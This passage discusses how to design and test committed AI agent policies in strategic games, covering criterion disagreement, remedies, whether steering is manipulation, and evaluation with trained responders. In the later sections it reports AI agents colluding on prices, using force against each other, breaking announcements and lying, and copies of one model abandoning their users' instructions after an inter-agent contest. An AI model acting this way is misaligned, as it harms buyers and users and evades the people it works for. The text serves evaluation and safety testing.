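Two designers can each choose a reasonable criterion and still produce a bad outcome together. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two agents need to choose the same option. Each pair of payoffs lists the first agent's payoff first.

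| | Second agent chooses A | Second agent chooses B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First agent chooses A | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First agent chooses B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Maximising the sum of payoffs selects A, and maximising the smaller payoff selects B. Maximising the product selects a shared coin toss between A and B, which gives the agents 3 and 1.5 on average. If one designer commits to the sum and the other to the smaller payoff, both agents get 0, the worst outcome under all three criteria. This happens even if each designer picks the criterion that benefits the other side.

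Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then had them play each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate, the agents typically cooperated. In a repeated version of the game above, and in a coin-collecting game with a similar conflict, agents that shared a criterion did slightly worse than agents trained together, and agents that didn't share one did much worse. In the coin game, some agents also treated the other's idea of fairness as defection and punished it.

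The researchers then gave each agent a list of acceptable criteria. Before punishing the other agent, an agent checks whether the other is following a different criterion. If so, it picks again at random from its own list. In the repeated version of the game above, the agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had nothing in common. Each agent in the experiments knew the other's payoffs, which real agents often won't.

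A flexible agent is easy to exploit because it ends up following whatever a rigid one insists on. Suppose the first agent's owner can make it flexible or have it accept only A. Against a flexible counterpart, it averages about 3 if it is flexible and 4 if it is rigid. Against a counterpart that accepts only B, it gets 2 if it is flexible and 0 if it is rigid. The owners are therefore playing Chicken, and each has a reason to commit first, as in a commitment race.

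Designers who agree on a criterion would also have to agree on how to choose between equally good outcomes. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for A, and 2 and 3 for B, two agents that both maximise the sum could still choose different options, because the sum is 5 either way.

Agents can also disagree about facts. Suppose one agent demands 3 units from another and threatens to do 10 units of damage if it refuses. The target can't tell whether the threat is binding, so it should give in only if it thinks the probability that it is binding is above 30%. If the target's estimate is 20% but the threatener expects it to be 50%, a threatener that can bind itself will make the threat, the target will refuse, and the threatener will do the damage. This wouldn't happen if they shared an estimate, because at 20% the threatener would know that the threat was useless, and at 50% the target would give in. Designers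 could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance how their agents will estimate such probabilities from evidence that both can see.

### Remedies and their costs

A designer who can't decide between criteria can look for a policy that does tolerably well under several of them. The next table compares policies for the game with options A and B, giving each policy's score as a percentage of the best possible score under each criterion. It assumes that both agents can follow a shared random signal.

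| Policy | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 100% | 50% | 89% |
| Always B | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| Coin toss | 90% | 75% | 100% |
| A two times in seven | 86% | 86% | 98% |

The last policy isn't the best under any criterion, but it never scores below 86%, so the designer loses at most 14% if one of the criteria turns out to be right. The method also can't correct an omission that all the criteria share. A designer could test a dozen formulas for combining the seller's and the customer's payoffs without noticing that they all leave out the neighbour.

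Another option is to guarantee that no one ends up worse off than without steering. This adds one linear constraint per person to the linear programs for computing a policy. In the quality game, the guarantee allows every *g* from one half to 1, so it prevents harm to the customer but doesn't ensure that they share in the gains. If the guarantee also covers the neighbour, it forbids good service unless someone compensates them. The seller and the customer gain 2 in total when service is always good, so they can afford the compensation as long as *h* is below 2.

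The guarantee protects only the people on its list. Brown and MacKay's steered rival passes the test, since it gets 0.76 instead of 0.75, but the buyers clearly fail it. The designer also has to estimate what would have happened without steering, which is difficult if the players could have ended up in any of several equilibria.

A guarantee can also protect people who don't deserve it. If the sellers in Brown and MacKay's example already had a cartel, a policy that restored competition would reduce each seller's profit from 1 to 0.75 and raise the buyers' gain from 1 to 2.25. A strict guarantee would rule out this policy because the sellers would lose. The designer therefore has to decide which starting point is fair, a value judgement that the guarantee was supposed to avoid.

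Consent and disclosure are attractive because a committed leader usually wants its counterpart to know its policy anyway. But disclosing the policy to the players doesn't protect anyone else. In Brown and MacKay's main model, the rival raises its price because it knows exactly how the algorithm will punish a lower one. Consent can also mean little, since a customer who gets good service half the time may accept the terms but gains nothing by doing so.

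Keeping a person in charge has similar limits. The participants in Hillenbrand and colleagues' experiment wrote their own rules, which let the dashboard influence them. Still, most human groups set lower prices than the reasoning models did, so human control may restrain prices even if it doesn't make them competitive.

Disclosing the policy to someone who can act for the people it affects would help more. A platform could act on the disclosure, because it can decide how often its sellers may change prices and what software they may use. But Brown and MacKay show that a platform that mainly cares about sellers' profits has an incentive to let some of them change prices faster and commit to a pricing policy. An authority that represents buyers has a better reason to use the information for buyers' benefit.

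Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, suggest letting the participants vote on the objective, such as the sum or product of their payoffs, or the smallest payoff. A policy-maker, acting as the leader in a Stackelberg game, then changes the rules of an economy to raise that objective, within a limit on how far it can change them. The participants respond in their own interest, then vote again, and the game repeats. In an apple-picking example, players choose between productivity and equality, and the leader taxes and redistributes what they collect.

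Participants may not vote truthfully, and the researchers leave open how far a voting rule could prevent this. Even truthful votes may reflect people's interests more than their values. Suppose a company plays the first agent's role in the game with options A and B, and each of its 100 customers plays the second agent's role. Each customer gets 1 if the objective is the sum of the payoffs and 2 if it is the smaller payoff, so the smaller payoff wins by 100 votes to 1. If one customer dealt with 100 companies, the sum would win by the same margin. Voting before people know their roles would make the result fairer, but that is rarely possible.

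The list of voters can also leave out people the outcome affects. The neighbour in the quality game needs a vote, and so do renters if landlords are choosing the aim of a pricing program. Some affected people, such as future customers, can't vote at all.

### Is steering manipulation?

Some people would object to steering even if the criterion were right, because the leader chooses its conduct for its effect on someone else's decision and so treats that person's reasoning as a mechanism to operate. Even if the designer means well, that person never agreed to be part of the plan.

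The objection is most persuasive when the counterpart is learning. One of Brown and MacKay's simulated rivals sees only its own prices and profits, and may not know that it has a competitor. Whenever the rival tries a lower price, the algorithm quickly lowers its own, so the rival gains few customers and learns that cutting prices isn't profitable. The profits it observes are real, but the algorithm's owner designed the price responses to teach it that lesson.

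Every policy influences others, so steering can't be faulted merely for influencing people. A seller who always gives bad service drives customers away, whether or not the designer considered that effect, and every value of *g* in the quality game affects the customer's choice. But this doesn't show that every kind of influence is acceptable.

One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the policy would still work if the counterpart fully understood it, including why the designer chose it. A commitment to good service would, because customers who understand it are more willing to buy. The model-free shaper that exploited a naive learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma fails this test, since a learner that understood the shaper's policy could have done better by always defecting.

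A policy can pass this test and still hurt the counterpart. In the Samaritan's dilemma, an agent that always helps gets 3 and the idle recipient gets 4. If the agent commits to helping only those who work, it gets 5 and the recipient gets 3. The total rises from 7 to 8 without any deception, but the recipient loses 1 and could fairly ask why the agent's idea of a good outcome should decide. Since the agent gains 2, it could pay the recipient 1 for working. Both would then get 4, leaving the recipient no worse off than before the commitment.

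## Testing a policy before and after release

A policy can fail even if the designer's calculations were right. Training may produce something slightly different from the intended policy, and real counterparts may not respond like the simulated ones. Designers can look for such failures in six steps:

1. Freeze the policy.
2. Train fresh counterparts to respond to it.
3. Record welfare at the worst best response found.
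4. Repeat with counterparts whose payoffs and skill differ.
5. Score the results under several welfare criteria.
6. After release, watch for drift.

### Freezing the policy

Freezing means stopping all training and fixing whatever else affects the agent's behaviour, such as its instructions and tools. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) lists frozen weights as the machine-learning equivalent of a credible commitment. An agent that is still learning isn't committed to a policy, and its good results may depend on counterparts that learned alongside it. Testing it with new counterparts can reveal this dependence.

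Freezing the policy also makes the second step easier, because a counterpart facing a fixed policy has an ordinary single-agent learning problem. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which tests an AI player of the bluffing game Liar's Poker, a small neural network was enough to serve as the responder.

This step can't catch changes the operator makes later. It can also miss harm done while the responders are still learning, which is when shapers like those in ShapeLLM exploit them. The designer should therefore record welfare during the responders' training as well as at the end.

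### Training counterparts to respond

Researchers who test game-playing programs usually measure exploitability. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it as a policy's performance against its worst-case opponent. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for a combination of policies, one for each of *n* players:

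exploitability = (1/*n*) × Σ (player's best-response payoff − player's current payoff).

Exploitability is the sum, over all players, of how much each could gain by switching to a best response to the others' current policies. It is zero exactly when the players' current policies form a Nash equilibrium.

Exploitability can mislead the designer of a committed leader, though keeping it low is a good aim in poker. In the quality game, suppose the seller always gives good service and the customer buys. The customer can't gain by switching, but the seller could gain 1 by giving bad service, so exploitability is 1/2. If the seller gives bad service and the customer stays away, exploitability is zero, though both are worse off. A committed leader won't deviate, so the designer needs to measure only the counterpart's best response and the welfare that results.

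A computer can find the exact best response in a small game, but this is impractical in a large one, so Timbers and colleagues train an approximate best response with search and reinforcement learning. Their estimates converged to the exact values in small games, and in large games the trained responses exploited even an agent trained with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing algorithm.

A trained responder may settle on a decent response and never find the best one, so its score is only a lower bound on what a counterpart could get. *NashDreamer* (2026) trains ten responders from different random starting points and uses the highest score instead of the average. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) uses three different learning methods and keeps the strongest responder. Using different methods is probably the better safeguard, since ten runs of one method may all miss the same good response.

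The designer can also check whether the search has failed. *NashDreamer* flags any responder that scores less than the tested policy gets against itself. For a leader, the designer can compare the responder with simple hand-written ones, such as a customer who always buys. The designer can also run the same training method on a small version of the game. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) computes the highest possible payoff against each opponent in two small poker games, then reports what share of it the trained agent reached. A high share in a small game is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee a high share in the full game.

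Training responders against a policy is still a much better test than using a fixed set of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze policies from several training methods and trained a new opponent against each. Each new opponent eventually won more than half its games.

A good policy can also look bad when the search for the counterpart's best response fails, as happened in one of McAvoy and colleagues' runs. Before blaming the policy, the designer should check whether the intended response would have given the counterpart a higher payoff than the response it learned.

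The responder must also have all the options that a real counterpart has. For example, if a simulated supplier can't change its promised delivery date, it can earn a punctuality bonus only by speeding up, so the bonus will look like a success and more training won't reveal the mistake.

### The worst best response

When several responses are almost equally good for the counterpart, the designer should record the lowest welfare that any of them produces. Suppose the seller gives good service 51% of the time. One trained customer buys and gets 1.02 on average, while another stays away and gets 1. The total payoff is 3.51 in the first case and 1.49 in the second. After 1,000 orders, the first customer's measured average has a standard error of about 0.03, which is larger than the margin of 0.02. The designer can't tell which response is better for the customer, so the cautious score is 1.49.

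When two responses give equal payoffs, responders may all happen to choose the same one. To try to produce the other choice, the designer can train some responders to maximise their own payoff minus a small fraction of total welfare. With a fraction of 0.01, a customer who is nearly indifferent about buying doesn't buy, but one who clearly gains from it still does.

When a test includes several counterparts, the designer should also vary their starting habits from run to run. If both hunters in a stag hunt start every run by chasing the stag, the test will never show them stuck hunting hares.

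### Different payoffs and different skill

The next step is to repeat the test with counterparts who want different things, such as customers with better alternatives to buying. An AI counterpart may also misunderstand its own user. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each spent about five minutes telling Claude what they like to read, and agents then traded books for them. The agents' rankings of ten books matched their users' on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but found that missing information about the users was the main reason the market fell short. A test should therefore include counterparts that choose well based on a slightly wrong idea of what their users want.

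Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, so a designer with a limited budget should try more models before more instructions.

The largest study of skill differences in this area is *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), in which five models from 2025 haggled over consumer goods in 15,000 simulated negotiations. The buyer and the seller each had a private limit price. Only two thirds of the listings had a price that would benefit both.

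Agents were bound by an offer once the other side accepted it, but they couldn't commit to rejecting later offers. The study therefore doesn't test firm commitments directly. The closest evidence is how buyers reacted to high opening prices and slow concessions.

| Seller | Opening price, as a multiple of its limit | Share of remaining gain conceded per round | Share of gains captured | Deals made when possible |
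| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 3.04 | 0.55 | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 2 | 0.43 | 72.6% | 91.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 captured the most of any sellers. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded slowly and made the fewest deals, while o3 started very high, then conceded faster, and both captured more and made more deals than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of firmness.

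The study gives clearer evidence about weak responders. When no price could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 still sold to o3 below its own minimum price in 11.5% of negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. When o3 faced a copy of itself, the seller never sold below its minimum. A perfect responder would reject such a deal, so a designer who tests only against strong responders would miss this harm. The designer should test weak responders separately and record how often they end up worse off than with no deal.

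A poorly chosen reward can also make a trained responder weak. Bergemann and colleagues trained small models to negotiate by rewarding them for their share of the gains, but the reward was zero both for walking away and for accepting a loss. When one of these models sold to o3-mini, its rate of losing deals rose from 0.25% to 6.5% during this stage of training. A leader that demands too much would look more successful against such responders than it really is.

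*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares language models with a fully rational benchmark. The models took about three rounds to agree, instead of the one or two that rational agents would need, and the delay used up some of the value. A policy that relies on a quick response can therefore lose value even if counterparts eventually choose what the designer intended.

Models also differ in how they understand announcements. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading models publicly announce their moves in six repeated games before acting. Some models treated the announcements as binding and others as non-binding. The resulting differences in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. The same model could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all of them in another. If a policy depends on counterparts believing what the leader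 announces, the designer should test it with each model the leader is likely to meet, in the game they will play.

### Counterparts built on one model

Testing with ten copies of one model differs from testing with ten different models because the copies can all make the same mistakes. Suppose each model has a 20% chance of misreading the policy. Ten models with independent errors would all misread it about once in 10 million cases, while ten copies that always make the same mistakes would all misread it 20% of the time.

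Anthropic found such similarity in its August 2026 experiments on interacting agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward. A policy that can handle one defector among many cooperators may not be able to handle many agents defecting at once.

In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale costs, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. A test with one seller and one customer wouldn't reveal this, so the designer also has to put several copies of the agent in the same market and record what buyers pay.

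In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible tasks. Each had to convert the same program to a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model and sorted the outcomes into four groups: one agent shut the others out by force, all but one gave up, the agents agreed on a truce, or the conflict was never settled.

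Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't settle, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. However, models in the Mythos class often used force before they agreed on a truce. Anthropic concludes that greater capability doesn't by itself make agents more cooperative, and that more capable agents can take forceful action sooner. A designer who scored only the final outcome would miss the damage done before the truce.

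A truce between agents can still be bad for the people they work for. In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. This ended the conflict, but nobody had asked those users whether they agreed to the contest.

### Scoring the results

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared models in business-school negotiation exercises and found that ranking them by payoff concealed differences in lying and reliability. The designer should therefore report each side's payoff, the payoffs of people outside the game, and how often the agent lies or breaks an agreement, then compute several welfare criteria from the same runs. This can show that a policy does well only under the criterion used to train it, but it will miss harm to people whose payoffs nobody recorded.

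Several measures can also go into one training objective. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, propose a method called SEPO that maximises

*J* = *u* − *λ*ₑ*e* − *λ*꜀*c* − *λ*ₓ*x*.

Here *u* is the agent's own payoff, *e* is exploitability, *c* is the rate of harmful collusion with a willing partner, and *x* is harm not counted in the agent's own payoff, such as how far the total payoff in a social dilemma falls below the best possible total. The researchers set each weight *λ* separately for each game. They estimate *e* as the average advantage that a few scripted opponents gain over the agent, so this doesn't measure worst-case exploitability.

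The researchers trained two small open models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, first to imitate examples of good play and then on the SEPO objective. The table shows *e* (lower is better) for the original models and for the trained versions they selected.

| Game | Gemma before | Gemma after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 0.63 | 0.63 | 5.00 | 1.25 |
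| Repeated auction | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Bargaining over one sum | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| Bargaining over several items | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 2.03 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.00 |

Exploitability fell in five of the ten cases, rose in four and stayed the same in one. The imitation stage often made the models too accommodating, and SEPO repaired some of that damage. In bargaining over several items, imitation raised Gemma's exploitability from 0.06 to 6.03, and SEPO brought it down to 0.14.

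The zeros in Kuhn poker are less impressive than they look, because they come from only two scripted opponents. A stricter test was available, since Kuhn poker has three cards and *AlphaExploitem* computes exact best responses in it.

The bargaining results also show that a combined score can hide a decline in one of its parts. Gemma's *J* rose from −0.32 to 2.19 even though its exploitability more than doubled, because its own payoff rose from 6.04 to 10.93. The tables don't report collusion separately, so readers can't tell whether the collusion penalty worked.

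It is also unclear how much of SEPO's improvement came from its exploitability penalties. The training method compares several attempts at the same game and strengthens the moves that score above average, so subtracting the same penalty from every attempt changes nothing. If two attempts earn 2 and 4, for example, subtracting 1 from both still leaves one 1 below average and the other 1 above. Arumugam and colleagues recognise this problem and say that they calculate exploitability separately for each attempt, but their printed algorithm subtracts one shared penalty from all attempts in a group, which would cancel out.

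### After release

The agent's behaviour can drift after release because of updates, changed instructions or further training, and even small changes can matter a lot. According to *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a small error in copying all the players' policies has a limited effect on their payoffs, but there is no general limit on its effect on exploitability, because best responses can change abruptly. If a seller's rate of good service slips from 51% to 49%, customers who know the rate leave, and the total payoff falls from 3.51 to 1.51. If it slips from 100% to 98%, they stay, and the total falls only from 4 to 3.98.

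The margin also affects how quickly the operator can notice a problem. Telling 51% from 49% with reasonable confidence takes about 2,500 orders, while telling 60% from 50% takes about 100. With a small margin, customers may leave before the operator has enough data to see why.

Operators should repeat the earlier steps after every update, even one meant to make the agent safer. In Arumugam and colleagues' poker experiment, Qwen's exploitability was zero after 75 training steps but 0.85 at the end of training, higher than before training began. Operators should also repeat the steps when a new model becomes widely used, because it can change the responses of thousands of customers' agents at once.

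Monitoring sales and complaints isn't enough to show whether an agent gets its users good deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold employees' belongings in December 2025, and Anthropic compared runs with stronger and weaker models. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that sellers got $2.68 more per item on average with the stronger model, and buyers paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The people who got worse deals didn't notice. To catch this, an operator has to check a sample of deals against an independent estimate of what each side could have got.
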